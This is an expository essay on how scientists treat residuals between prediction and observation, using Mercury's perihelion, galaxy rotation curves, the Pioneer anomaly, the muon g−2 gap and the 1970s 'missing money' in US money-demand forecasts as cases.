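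Einstein had tried the same calculation before. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes a 1913 manuscript in which he and his friend Michele Besso applied an earlier draft of the theory. They first got 1,821 arcseconds, because they had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large. With the right mass, the draft theory gave 18, less than half of what they needed. They looked for the rest in the Sun's rotation, but its effect was much too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein kept working on the draft theory anyway and did not publish the 18. He later gave it as one of his reasons for abandoning the draft, so Mercury had some influence on the final theory, but he could not have tuned the final formula to give 43.

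Einstein's formula could also be tested on other planets. It gave an advance of 4 arcseconds per century for the Earth and 1 for Mars, but astronomers in 1915 put the unexplained advance at 11 and 9. Einstein replied that these orbits were too close to circles for the astronomers' figures to be reliable, and that astronomers had established an advance only for Mercury. The table gives later measurements, which Smith collected in 1999, in arcseconds per century.

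| Planet | Unexplained by Newton's law | Altered exponent | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.11 ± 0.45 | 43.37 | 42.98 |
| Venus | 8.4 ± 4.8 | 16.98 | 8.61 |
| Earth | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 10.45 | 3.84 |
| Mars | 1.36 | 5.55 | 1.35 |

Both laws fit Mercury, but the altered exponent adds the same angle per revolution to every orbit, while Einstein's formula adds less to larger orbits. Radar measurements have since narrowed the figures to 8.65 arcseconds per century for Venus and 3.85 for the Earth, very close to Einstein's values and far below those from the altered exponent.

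### How discrepancies became evidence

Smith uses this history to argue that astronomers tested Newton's law by seeking the causes of discrepancies, not by counting successful predictions, as is commonly thought. They nearly always knew of some discrepancy, but they did not treat it as a refutation. They assumed that the law was exact, calculated the orbit that the known causes would produce, and asked what other cause could explain the difference. The new cause had to have further effects that they could check, as Neptune did by also disturbing Saturn. They then added it to the known causes and calculated again, which usually exposed a smaller discrepancy. Smith calls this "closing the loop". Newton's law would fail only if nobody could find a suitable cause for a clear discrepancy.

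Smith's best example of success concerns the Moon. Brown's full theory of its motion, published in 1919, included more than 1,400 gravitational effects and one extra term that he could not derive from gravity. Without that term, the Moon strayed from its predicted position by up to 15 arcseconds, in a wave lasting roughly 225 years. Either an unknown force was acting on the Moon or the Earth was rotating unevenly. Astronomers used the Earth's rotation as their clock, so uneven rotation would make every body appear to stray in proportion to its speed, and Mercury would show the same wave at about a third of the size. In 1939 the British astronomer Harold Spencer Jones found that wave in Mercury's motion and matching waves in the apparent motions of the Sun and Venus. He had first added Einstein's 43 arcseconds to Mercury's baseline, which helped to reveal the wave.

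In the same way, Mercury's 43 arcseconds meant something only because astronomers had accounted for the other 5,557. The figure can serve as evidence for Einstein's theory even though they used Newton's law to obtain it, because Einstein required his theory to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak. The two theories' predictions for the pull of the other planets on Mercury differ by far less than the observations could detect.

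Fifty-six years passed between Le Verrier's announcement and Einstein's explanation, which is a difficulty for this account if an unexplained discrepancy can refute the law. Part of the reason for the delay is that Mercury's discrepancy was one of several. In 1895 Newcomb listed four discrepancies among the inner planets. The one in Mercury's perihelion was 29 times the probable error, and the other three were two or three times the probable error. One of the three concerned the plane of Venus's orbit, and the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys questioned general relativity because it did not explain this discrepancy. It disappeared when the astronomer Raynor Duncombe recalculated Venus's motion in the 1950s, and he could not find out why. Encke's comet and Halley's comet had also strayed from their predicted motions, and those anomalies did not require a new law of gravity. Smith quotes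 the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that no single disagreement "stands up and waves a flag" to show that it is important.

Mercury's discrepancy was too large to dismiss as noise, but astronomers could not tell from its size whether the cause was unseen matter or a new law. Smith's test doesn't settle this, because it has no rule for when to stop looking for a cause. Astronomers could rule out a planet, a ring or a particular exponent, but someone could always propose another arrangement of dust. Smith accepts that the failed searches alone did not expose the limits of Newton's law. Exposing them took a rival theory that explained the remainder and preserved the rest of the budget. His account is therefore more useful for explaining why the 43 arcseconds were strong evidence in 1915 than for deciding what an astronomer in 1900 should have concluded from them.

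### The same choice in galaxies

Astronomers now face a similar choice about galaxies. In the outer parts of a spiral galaxy, stars and gas orbit at roughly the same speed over a wide range of distances from the center. If the visible matter supplied all the gravity, their speeds would fall with distance, because most of that matter lies inside their orbits. Most astronomers attribute the extra speed to dark matter, which is unseen and surrounds each galaxy in a large halo. (Some AI researchers have borrowed the name for the unexplained parts of neural networks.) The main alternative is Modified Newtonian Dynamics, or MOND, which the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983. It changes the law of gravity or of inertia at very small accelerations.

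The extra speed follows a regular pattern. From the visible matter, astronomers calculate the acceleration that Newton's law predicts at each point in a galaxy, g_bar. From the rotation speed v at radius R they get the actual acceleration, g_obs = v²/R. *The Rotation Curve of the Milky Way* (2026) gives the formula that connects the two, the radial acceleration relation, which Stacy McGaugh and colleagues published in 2016:

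g_obs = g_bar ÷ [1 − exp(−√(g_bar/g†))]

The constant g† is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, some 80 billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface. Where g_bar is well above g†, the actual and predicted accelerations are almost equal and Newton's law works. The actual acceleration is 1.6 times the predicted one where g_bar equals g†, and 10.5 times where g_bar is a hundredth of g†. The relation fits 2,693 points in 153 galaxies with a typical scatter of about 35%.

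The residual can therefore be predicted almost entirely from the visible matter. A wrong formula would produce this pattern, as in the imaginary machine whose model left out friction, but so would a missing variable that varied closely with the visible matter, like a z that moves with x.

Supporters of modified gravity emphasise that they predicted the relation. *A correlation predicting galaxies without dark matter* (2026) traces it to Milgrom's work of 1983, and notes that dark and visible matter would have to be arranged so that it holds at every distance from a galaxy's centre. *Cusps, cores, and one acceleration* (2026) extends the test to all 175 galaxies in the same database and finds that measurement errors could account for all the scatter. Standard models of dark-matter haloes can match the relation only if researchers adjust each halo's concentration, and the adjustments conflict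 with the expected link between concentration and mass. The relation also works for our own galaxy. At 20 kiloparsecs (about 65,000 light years) from the centre, it gives an orbital speed between 194 and 227 kilometres per second, and two recent measurements give about 207 and 212.

Those who favour dark matter attribute the relation to how galaxies form. Dantas, Ribeiro and Capelato (2026), in *The Radial Acceleration Relation in Galaxies and Clusters*, start from the virial theorem, which links the motions in a stable system to its gravity, and apply it to visible and dark matter together. In their model, the coupling between the two produces both the characteristic acceleration and the small scatter without a new law. This shows that dark matter can produce such a relation, although explaining a known pattern is weaker evidence than predicting it. Evidence beyond galaxy rotation also supports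 dark matter, including the pattern of the radiation left over from the early universe. MOND still leaves some of the gravity in galaxy clusters unexplained.

The best test is to look for galaxies in which visible matter no longer determines the acceleration. *The Rotation Curve of the Milky Way* cites a 2019 study by Chiara Di Paolo and colleagues, who found that dwarf disc galaxies and other faint galaxies depart from the curve in a way that depends on radius and luminosity. *The radial acceleration relation at the EDGE of galaxy formation* (2025) examines even smaller dwarf galaxies. Within a single dwarf, the actual acceleration can differ between places where the visible matter predicts the same value, and the dwarfs also differ considerably from one another. Their accelerations are higher than the relation predicts, and simulated dwarfs with dark matter behave similarly.

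Tides from the Milky Way could disturb such small galaxies and explain the mismatch under modified gravity, but the study finds no sign of strong tides in its sample. It concludes that the smallest dwarfs need dark matter. These galaxies test the relation much as the Moon tested Hall's exponent, but the test is less clean because many dwarfs have no orderly rotation, so astronomers must infer the acceleration from the random motions of their stars.

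## The Pioneer spacecraft and the muon: residuals that came from the baseline

Astronomers recalculated Mercury's orbit many times, but the unexplained 43 arcseconds remained. Two later anomalies were also real discrepancies between observation and prediction, but they disappeared when physicists improved the predictions. One was in the motion of the two Pioneer spacecraft leaving the solar system, and the other was in the magnetism of the muon, a subatomic particle.

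### The acceleration of Pioneer 10 and 11

NASA launched Pioneer 10 in 1972 and Pioneer 11 in 1973. To track them, a ground station sent a radio signal at a precisely known frequency, the spacecraft returned it, and the station measured how much the frequency had shifted. This Doppler shift indicates how fast the spacecraft is moving away. The baseline was the shift expected from the calculated orbit. It depended on the gravity of the Sun and planets, the pressure of sunlight, the firings of the thrusters, the positions of the ground stations and the effect of the thin gas between the planets on radio waves.

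The residuals drifted steadily. Turyshev, Nieto and Anderson, in *The Pioneer Anomaly and Its Implications*, give the drift as about 6 × 10⁻⁹ hertz per second towards higher frequencies, which meant that the spacecraft were receding slightly more slowly than predicted. As a fraction of the signal's frequency, the drift is 2.92 × 10⁻¹⁸ per second, a figure from the same researchers' *Lessons Learned from the Pioneers 10/11*. Multiplying by the speed of light turns it into an acceleration:

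2.92 × 10⁻¹⁸ × 2.998 × 10⁸ = 8.75 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared

After a long study of possible errors, *Study of the anomalous acceleration of Pioneer 10 and 11* (Anderson, Laing and colleagues, 2002) put the acceleration at (8.74 ± 1.33) × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s² towards the Sun. This is about 11 billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface, but within a year it would leave a spacecraft more than 400 kilometres short of its predicted position. The value was 6.6 times its stated uncertainty. Craig Markwardt's *Independent Confirmation of the Pioneer 10 Anomalous Acceleration* analysed the Pioneer 10 data separately and found the same effect, so a mistake in the first team's calculations was unlikely.

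Many physicists suspected that gravity departs from its known law far from the Sun. In 2005, Joel Brownstein and John Moffat proposed a modified theory of gravity to explain the acceleration. Like Hall's exponent, such a law had to fit the motions of the planets. Radio ranging to the Viking landers on Mars ruled out an extra acceleration of this size on the Earth or Mars, so the new effect would have had to begin beyond Mars.

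### Recoil from the spacecraft's own heat

Other researchers blamed heat. The Pioneers ran on generators warmed by decaying plutonium, and nearly all of that warmth eventually left as radiation. Radiation carries momentum, so a spacecraft that emits more of it in one direction recoils in the other:

acceleration = ηQ ÷ (mc)

Here Q is the heat given off per second, m is the spacecraft's mass and c is the speed of light. The efficiency η would be 1 if all the heat left in a single direction and 0 if it left evenly in all directions. Producing the observed acceleration in a spacecraft of about 250 kilograms takes about 65 watts of heat radiated in one direction. The generators gave off 2,578 watts in 1972, so an imbalance of 2.5% would have been enough.

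Researchers had known about this recoil from the start. The review *The Pioneer Anomaly* (2010) concludes that earlier analyses had underestimated it, and cites a simplified model in which it came to about 67% of the anomaly. To improve the estimate, researchers needed the spacecraft's design documents and the temperatures and voltages that the two Pioneers had radioed home. Slava Turyshev and his colleagues recovered these, along with tracking files in obsolete formats. The tracking files extended the usable record for Pioneer 10 from 11.5 to 23.1 years and nearly tripled the one for Pioneer 11.

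With the longer record, researchers could look for structure in the residual acceleration. Heat from the spacecraft should push it along its spin axis, which pointed roughly at the Earth, and the push should fade as the power supply ran down. Drag from dust would act along the line of flight. A new law of gravity would most naturally pull towards the Sun, with a strength that depended on distance rather than date.

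Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2011), in *Support for temporally varying behavior of the Pioneer anomaly*, found that a fading acceleration fitted better than a constant one. It reduced the typical residual from 3.67 to 2.06 thousandths of a hertz for Pioneer 11, but only from 4.98 to 4.58 for Pioneer 10. The acceleration's half-life averaged about 27 years. The plutonium fuel has a half-life of 88 years, but the parts that turned its heat into electricity also wore out, so the heat from the electrical equipment fell much faster than the heat from the plutonium.

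Data from one spacecraft cannot separate the effect of time from that of distance, because the spacecraft moves outward as it ages, but comparing the two Pioneers helps. At the start of 1985, Pioneer 10 was about 34 AU from the Sun and Pioneer 11 about 20 AU. The fitted accelerations for that date are nevertheless nearly equal, at 8.9 and 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², as one would expect from two spacecraft of the same design and similar age.

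The direction of the unexplained acceleration only partly narrowed down its cause. The team could exclude the line of flight, which for Pioneer 11 in 1980 was 32° away from the best-fitting direction. But from so far out the Sun and the Earth are only a few degrees apart, and the tracking data were too noisy to distinguish a pull towards the Sun from a push along the spin axis, which pointed towards the Earth.

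Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly*, then calculated the recoil. They built a computer model of Pioneer 10 from its blueprints, with about 3,300 surface elements, entered the recorded power use, and calculated how much heat left in each direction at eleven distances between 3 and 80 AU. The model's temperatures had to match the readings from the spacecraft. Separately, they added a recoil term to the orbit calculation and estimated its size from the tracking data.

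The heat model accounted for about 80% of the recoil needed to explain the tracking data, roughly 35% from the generators and 45% from the electrical equipment. Its uncertainty was 26% of the anomalous acceleration, so the missing 20% was not significant. Nearly all of that uncertainty came from the paint on the generators, because nobody had measured how decades of sunlight change the way the paint radiates heat. The decay rates also agreed within their errors, with a half-life of 37 ± 7 years for the calculated recoil and 29 ± 2 years for the tracking data.

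The uncertainty is wide enough that a much smaller unexplained acceleration could still be present, and the team did not model Pioneer 11 in the same detail. But such an acceleration is no longer needed to explain the data. The heat explanation also has an advantage over the modified laws because the researchers derived most of the effect from blueprints and temperature readings, without adjusting it to fit the orbit.

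### What physicists measure in a muon

The muon is a particle like the electron but about 200 times heavier. It behaves like a tiny bar magnet whose strength is given by a number called g. For an isolated muon, g would be exactly 2. In quantum theory, g is slightly larger because the muon constantly emits and reabsorbs other particles. Every kind of particle contributes to this excess, including any not yet discovered. Physicists quote the excess as a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00116592.

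At Fermilab, near Chicago, muons circled in a magnetic ring with a radius of 7.1 metres. The field turns a muon's magnetic axis slightly faster than the muon circles the ring, and the difference between the two rates is proportional to a. The muons decay into positrons, and the number of high-energy positrons reaching the detectors rises and falls at a rate equal to this difference. The experimenters measured the field using protons in water.

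In April 2021 Fermilab announced its first result, which confirmed a measurement made at Brookhaven National Laboratory some twenty years earlier. The combined result was 4.2 standard deviations (sigma) above the prediction of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Random error alone would produce a gap this large about once in 40,000 tries. Physicists usually require 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

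The table gives the budget for a, in units of 10⁻¹¹. The first column uses a 2020 prediction by the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group of physicists, and the 2021 measurement. The second comes from the group's update, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025).

| Part | 2020–21 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 116,584,718.9 | 116,584,718.8 |
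| Weak force | 153.6 | 154.4 |
| Hadronic vacuum polarisation | 6,845 ± 40 | 7,045 ± 61 |
| Hadronic light-by-light scattering | 92 ± 18 | 115.5 ± 9.9 |
| Total prediction | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 116,592,033 ± 62 |
| Measurement | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 |
| Gap | 251 ± 59 | 38 ± 63 |

### Two calculations of the hadronic part

Almost the entire revision is in one row. Hadrons are particles made of quarks, and hadronic vacuum polarisation is the effect of quarks that briefly appear and vanish near the muon. Physicists can't calculate this effect with the usual method of adding up ever smaller corrections, because the strong force between quarks is too powerful.

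In the data-driven method, physicists take the answer from other experiments. When an electron and a positron collide and annihilate, they sometimes produce hadrons, and the rate at which they do so fixes the contribution to the muon:

contribution = (αm/3π)² ∫ [K(s)/s²] R(s) ds

R(s) is the rate of hadron production relative to a standard rate for muon pairs, and s is the square of the collision energy. α is the strength of electromagnetism, m is the muon's mass and K is a known function that varies slowly. Dividing by s² gives the most weight to low energies, where the collisions mostly produce pairs of pions, and these pairs account for almost three quarters of the total. An error of 1% in the pion rate therefore changes the prediction by about 50 units, nearly as much as the uncertainty of the gap in 2021.

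The other method, lattice QCD, simulates quarks on a grid of points in space and time instead of using measured pion rates. Physicists repeat the simulation with finer grids and larger volumes, then extrapolate to a continuous, unlimited space. For years the results were too imprecise to be useful. Then the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal group (BMW) reached an uncertainty below 1% and published its result on the day of Fermilab's announcement. Its value was much higher than the data-driven one and close to the value needed to match the measurement. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, report that other lattice groups have since confirmed it. For the 2024 update, BMW's researchers multiplied their data by random numbers that they did not learn until the analysis was complete, so that they could not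 steer it towards a preferred answer.

Meanwhile, in 2023, CMD-3, an experiment in Novosibirsk, reported a pion rate well above the earlier measurements used in the data-driven method. Aliberti and colleagues judged that the experiments now disagreed too much to average, found no scientific reason to discard any of them, and based the new prediction on lattice results alone. The leading hadronic term rose from 6,931 to 7,132, a shift of five times the uncertainty quoted in 2020.

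They published this value on 28 May 2025, six days before Fermilab announced its final measurement. In *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) report a precision of 127 parts per billion, more than four times better than Brookhaven's. The gap is now 38 ± 63 units, or 0.6 sigma. In April 2026 the BMW group and its collaborators published in *Nature* a hybrid calculation that uses collider data only at low energies, where the experiments agree. Its prediction is within 0.5 sigma of the measurement.

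### The disagreement among the colliders

Nobody has found the mistake in the old calculation, so Penn State's *Particle thought to break physics followed rules all along* (2026) was too simple in calling the old discrepancy "a fluke in calculation, not nature". The discrepancy is now in the collider data. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, calculated a smaller, related term and found it 4.6 sigma away from data-driven values that leave out CMD-3. The pion rates from CMD-3 and KLOE, an Italian experiment, differ by more than 5 sigma at some energies. According to Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Big Quantum Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up*, physicists have examined the CMD-3 result closely without finding a fault.

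In November 2026 the BaBar experiment in California published a second analysis of its collisions, *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e-→π+π-(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026). It used about twice as much data as the 2009 analysis and distinguished pions from muons by the angles at which they fly apart, instead of by their signals in the detector. The pion contribution rose from 5,133 ± 38 to 5,259 ± 52 units. The new value is compatible with CMD-3 and the lattice calculations, but differs by 4.2 sigma from KLOE and by 3.0 sigma from the Chinese experiment BESIII. This makes the higher rate more credible, though the disagreement with KLOE and BESIII is still unexplained. *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026) leaves open two possibilities: inconsistencies among the experiments, or new physics that affects the electron–positron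 collisions.

### Errors missing from the list

The 4.2 sigma of 2021 was the gap divided by the combined uncertainty of measurement and prediction:

251 ÷ √(41² + 43²) = 4.2

The denominator of this fraction leaves out any error that nobody has thought of. If the physicists had allowed a further 200 units for the chance that the collider data were wrong, the gap would have been 1.2 sigma. More precise measurement does not correct for such an omission. If they had kept the 2020 prediction, Fermilab's final result would have raised the significance to 5.8 sigma, enough to claim a discovery. For the Pioneers, the physicists had listed the error but underestimated it. In both cases the calculation correctly showed that the listed errors, at their estimated sizes, could not explain the residual. It did not show that the cause was new physics, because an error in any part of the baseline can produce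 a residual.

The measurement had unlisted errors as well. Before finishing, the Fermilab team found three corrections to its earlier runs, one of them for a sign error. All three happened to act in the same direction and moved one earlier result by 98 parts per billion, more than the 78 that the team now allows for all systematic errors in that result. One correction, for detectors that became slightly less sensitive when many particles arrived at once, also largely explained a slow drift left in the residuals of earlier fits. These shifts came to only about 11 units, far too little to explain the gap of 251.

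*Why Solving the Muon Puzzle Doesn't Solve the Puzzle* (2025), a post on the physicist's blog 4gravitons, argues that the deeper question is how experts became so confident in conflicting results. Part of the answer is that repeating a calculation can expose only the errors that the two versions do not share. Markwardt's analysis could reveal a mistake in the first team's orbit calculation, but not an underestimate of heat that both analyses relied on. Lattice QCD calculations did not use the pion data, so they could cast doubt on those data.

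Such errors are easier to find when the residual has structure. The Pioneer residual had a direction and changed over the years, so researchers could compare it with how each suspected cause would behave. The muon gap was a single number, so any missing contribution of the right size could explain it. To get more points of comparison, lattice researchers split the hadronic calculation into short, medium and long time intervals, each of which can also be calculated from collider data. The medium interval gives extra weight to energies near 0.77 billion electronvolts, where pion production peaks and the collider experiments disagree most.

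## Money demand after 1973: testing forecast errors for structure

Economists who forecast how much money people hold get a new residual every quarter, rather than a single number like the muon gap, so they can test them for patterns. In the early 1970s a simple equation predicted American money holdings very well. From 1974 its forecasts were too high quarter after quarter, and the shortfall became known as the "missing money".

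### The equation before 1974

The money in question is M1, which is currency plus the deposits in checking accounts. Those accounts paid no interest at the time. People hold M1 to make payments, so they should want more of it when incomes rise and less when interest rates rise, because the same money could earn interest elsewhere. They also take time to adjust, so this quarter's holdings depend partly on last quarter's. Goldfeld (1973), in *The Demand for Money Revisited*, fitted an equation with these ingredients to 83 quarters of data, from 1952 to 1972:

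ln m = 0.271 + 0.193 ln y − 0.019 ln r₁ − 0.045 ln r₂ + 0.717 ln m₋₁

Here m is M1 divided by the price level, and m₋₁ is its value a quarter earlier. Income, y, is the gross national product (GNP), also adjusted for prices. The interest rates are those on short-term company debt (r₁) and on savings deposits at banks (r₂). Because the equation uses logarithms, a 1% rise in income raises money holdings by 0.193% in the same quarter. Since m also depends on m₋₁, the effect builds over later quarters, eventually reaching 0.193 ÷ (1 − 0.717) = 0.68%.

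The equation explained 99.5% of the variance, with a typical residual of 0.43%. Goldfeld also refitted it to data ending in each year from 1961 to 1972, forecast the following four quarters each time, and found no marked instability.

### Ten quarters of errors

Three years later, Goldfeld (1976), in *The Case of the Missing Money*, fitted the equation to data up to the end of 1973 and extrapolated it over the next ten quarters. The table gives the results in billions of 1972 dollars. The dynamic forecasts use the equation's own forecast for the previous quarter as m₋₁, while the static forecasts use the actual figure.

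| Quarter | Actual M1 | Dynamic forecast | Dynamic error | Static error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 Q1 | 244.4 | 245.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 1974 Q2 | 241.2 | 244.1 | −3.0 | −1.8 |
| 1974 Q3 | 236.7 | 242.5 | −5.8 | −3.1 |
| 1974 Q4 | 232.3 | 241.8 | −9.5 | −4.2 |
| 1975 Q1 | 226.9 | 241.6 | −14.7 | −6.3 |
| 1975 Q2 | 228.6 | 242.6 | −14.0 | −1.0 |
| 1975 Q3 | 228.7 | 243.8 | −15.1 | −4.1 |
| 1975 Q4 | 226.1 | 245.4 | −19.4 | −7.0 |
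| 1976 Q1 | 225.9 | 248.2 | −22.3 | −5.7 |
| 1976 Q2 | 227.9 | 250.3 | −22.3 | −3.7 |

Every error is negative, so people held less money than the equation predicted. By the middle of 1976 the forecast was 9.8% too high. When Goldfeld fitted the same equation to data ending in mid-1971, it was off by only 2.6% after ten quarters.

The static errors are much smaller because each static forecast starts from the previous quarter's actual M1, which already includes the shortfall accumulated so far. In this table, each dynamic error is roughly that quarter's static error plus 85% of the previous dynamic error. At that rate, if the static error were $4 billion every quarter, the dynamic error would grow until it leveled off at about $27 billion.

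Goldfeld then broke the shortfall down by type of money and by holder. The equation still worked for currency, but its error for checking deposits was 14.3% in mid-1976. With separate equations for each group of holders, the error came to $18.7 billion, including $9.8 billion for businesses and $8.8 billion for households.

Finding the cause was harder. One idea was that high interest rates push companies to learn ways of managing with less cash, which they keep using after rates fall. To represent this, Goldfeld added the highest interest rate reached so far to his equation. His best version cut the error for mid-1976 to 2.2%, but he called such equations "only a mirage of an explanation". When he fitted that version to earlier data and forecast a year ahead, it did worse than a conventional equation in six of the eight years before the trouble began.

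He could also count some of the new accounts that let people earn interest on money they might otherwise have kept in checking. These accounts and a fall in the balances that banks required of business borrowers together explained $5 billion to $6 billion, about a fifth of the error. He concluded that the paper was "rather a failure" as an attempt to explain the shortfall.

The residuals themselves also had to be checked. In *Some Problems of Money Demand* (1976), Enzler, Johnson and Paulus proposed a measure of income that gave more weight to spending that involves many payments. They reported that it reduced the error for early 1976 from 8.5% to 7.3%. Goldfeld found a mistake in their arithmetic. The corrected figures were 11.5% and 11.4%, so the new measure accounted for almost none of the error.

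If people had simply moved money into savings accounts, M2, a broader total that includes those accounts, should still have matched its forecasts. Goldfeld's M2 equation was off by only 0.8% in mid-1976, though he distrusted the result. Porter, Simpson and Mauskopf (1979) used a different M2 equation, and its forecast was already 3.2% too high by the end of 1975.

### What the standard tests detect

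Ten errors of the same sign are easy to notice. Econometricians use formal tests to find less obvious patterns, and the table lists five common tests.

| Test | Procedure | Pattern it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Durbin–Watson | Compare each residual with the one before it | Correlation between neighbouring residuals |
| Breusch–Godfrey | Regress the residuals on the model's inputs and on several earlier residuals | Correlation over longer intervals, even if the model includes last period's outcome |
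| Chow | Fit the equation separately before and after a chosen date | A change in the coefficients at that date |
| RESET | Add squares and higher powers of the fitted values to the equation | A curve or another wrong functional form |
| White | Regress the squared residuals on the inputs, their squares and their products | Scatter that changes with the inputs |

The Durbin–Watson statistic is simple enough to compute by hand. If eₜ is the residual at time t, then

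d = sum of (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² ÷ sum of eₜ²

The residuals (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) change only once, from 1 to −1, and the square of that change is 4. The six squared residuals add up to 6, so d = 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. The residuals (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) change at all five steps, and each change has a square of 4, so d = 20 ÷ 6 = 3.33. Uncorrelated residuals give a value near 2. Long runs of the same sign push d towards 0, and constant alternation pushes it towards 4. With only six residuals, even a d of 0.67 could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that the residuals are correlated.

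The same formula gives 0.32 for Goldfeld's ten static errors. His 1973 equation had a value of 1.73, but this is weak evidence that its errors were uncorrelated, because the inputs include last quarter's money, which biases the statistic towards 2. The Breusch–Godfrey test corrects this weakness.

The Chow test compares sums of squared residuals. Let S be the sum from one fit to all n observations, S₁ and S₂ the sums from the two separate fits, and k the number of coefficients. Then

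F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) ÷ (n − 2k)]

Fitting two periods separately always leaves smaller residuals than fitting them together, and F compares that improvement with what the extra coefficients would bring by chance. Without a break, F should be around 1. In 1973 Goldfeld split his data at the end of 1961 and got 0.84, which gave no sign of a break. He noted that the test was not strictly valid for an equation like his, but a more suitable one led to the same conclusion. Both tests could only cover dates for which he had data, and the equation failed soon afterward.

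Different tests can also disagree about the same errors. *The Demand for M1 in the U.S.A., 1960-1988* (Baba, Hendry and Starr, 1992) fitted Goldfeld's type of equation to revised data and tested the ten quarters again. A version of the Chow test for forecasts no longer rejected the equation. But the ratio of the squared forecast errors to the scatter before 1974 was 7.6, when it should have been about 1. The results differ mainly because only the Chow test allows for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

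None of these tests identifies a cause. If a model omits a variable that changes slowly, its residuals will be correlated over time. If that variable suddenly starts changing faster, the Chow test may indicate a break, even though people have followed the same rule throughout.

### Correcting the errors or changing the equation

When residuals were correlated, many economists kept the equation and modelled the correlation. They assumed that each error included a fixed fraction ρ of the previous one, estimated ρ along with the other coefficients, and reported the corrected result. They usually used the Cochrane–Orcutt procedure, as Goldfeld did in 1973, when he estimated ρ at 0.414.

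Hendry and Mizon (1978), in *Serial Correlation as a Convenient Simplification, not a Nuisance*, objected to this habit in a comment on a Bank of England study of money demand. A short derivation shows the problem. Suppose that

yₜ = bxₜ + uₜ, with uₜ = ρuₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ε is pure noise. The previous error, uₜ₋₁, equals yₜ₋₁ − bxₜ₋₁. Substituting it gives

yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + bxₜ − ρbxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

This is a special case of a more general equation in which last period's values have coefficients of their own:

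yₜ = αyₜ₋₁ + β₀xₜ + β₁xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The correction is valid only if β₁ = −αβ₀. Econometricians call this a common-factor restriction, and they can test it by fitting the general equation first. If it holds, modeling the errors as correlated simplifies the equation by one coefficient. If it fails, the errors are probably correlated because the model describes the response to x badly.

The restriction means that y responds fully to x at once and only the disturbances carry over from one period to the next. If α = 0.5 and β₀ = 1, the restriction requires β₁ to be −0.5, and a lasting rise of 1 in x raises y by (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1. If β₁ is really 0.25, the rise in y builds up over time to 1.25 ÷ 0.5 = 2.5, and an economist who assumed the restriction would miss most of it.

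A low Durbin–Watson value shows that the errors are not independent, but not that they follow the particular process the correction assumes. When Baba and colleagues tested the restriction on Goldfeld's equation, the data strongly rejected it. Mizon (1995), in *A simple message for autocorrelation correctors: Don't*, gave an example in which the errors do follow the assumed process and the correction can still settle on the wrong coefficients, however much data there is.

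### Spurious regressions

Correlated residuals can also be a sign that the variables in a regression are unrelated. Granger (1974), writing with Paul Newbold, pointed out that adjacent values in economic series are usually very highly correlated. They simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series that move up or down by a random step each period. When they regressed one series in a pair on the other, the result was significant by the usual test about three quarters of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

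Two wandering series often drift in the same or opposite directions for long stretches, so a least-squares regression can show a link between them even if they are unrelated. The residuals of such a regression also wander, which makes the Durbin–Watson value close to 0. Granger and Newbold advised suspicion whenever that value is lower than the share of variance explained. *Statistical Misspecification Testing* (Mayo and Spanos, 2004) makes spurious regression a central problem in its account of how to check the assumptions behind a linear regression.

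One remedy is to work with changes from one period to the next, which removes the drift but also discards information about how the levels are related. Sometimes two series each drift, but the gap between them keeps returning to a normal size, as it should for income and money. Economists call such series cointegrated.

Drift also makes the share of variance explained a poor guide to an equation's accuracy. Baba and colleagues fitted an equation of the older type to the level of money, using their own choice of variables. It explained 99.6% of the variance, with a typical residual of 0.58%. Their preferred equation, for the quarterly change in money, explained only 89% but had a typical residual of 0.39%. The level of money varies far more than its quarterly change, so an equation for the level can explain nearly all the variance and still make larger errors.

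### An arrest in the case of the missing money

By the late 1980s, any explanation had to account for M1 falling short of the forecasts in 1974–76 and exceeding them in 1982–83 and 1985–86. This ruled out some earlier explanations. A 1980 model, which again used past peaks in interest rates to account for the spread of cash management, fit the missing money well. But when interest rates reached new peaks, the model predicted a further fall in money holdings that did not occur.

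Baba and colleagues thought that the demand for money had been stable all along and that the equations were wrong. They started with about 40 coefficients, including up to six quarters of past values, and removed those that the data did not clearly support, which left 14. In the long run, their equation implies

ln m = 1.41 + 0.5 ln y − 3.90R − 5.65S − 1.43π + 3.45V + 1.74N

R is the interest rate on one-month government bills, S is how much more long-term government bonds yield than those bills, and π is inflation. V measures the risk of holding long-term bonds by how much their returns have recently varied. N is the interest on new kinds of checking account, which the equation phases in over five years because people take time to learn about the accounts. In the full equation, money holdings return to this long-run level by closing about 25% of the gap each quarter.

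The main new candidate explanation for the forecast errors was the risk term, V. When bonds are risky, people keep more of their wealth as money. V was at a low point at the end of 1973, just before money holdings fell short of forecasts, and at a peak at the end of 1981, just before holdings rose unexpectedly. A rise in V from its average of 0.026 to that peak of 0.051 would increase money holdings by about 9%.

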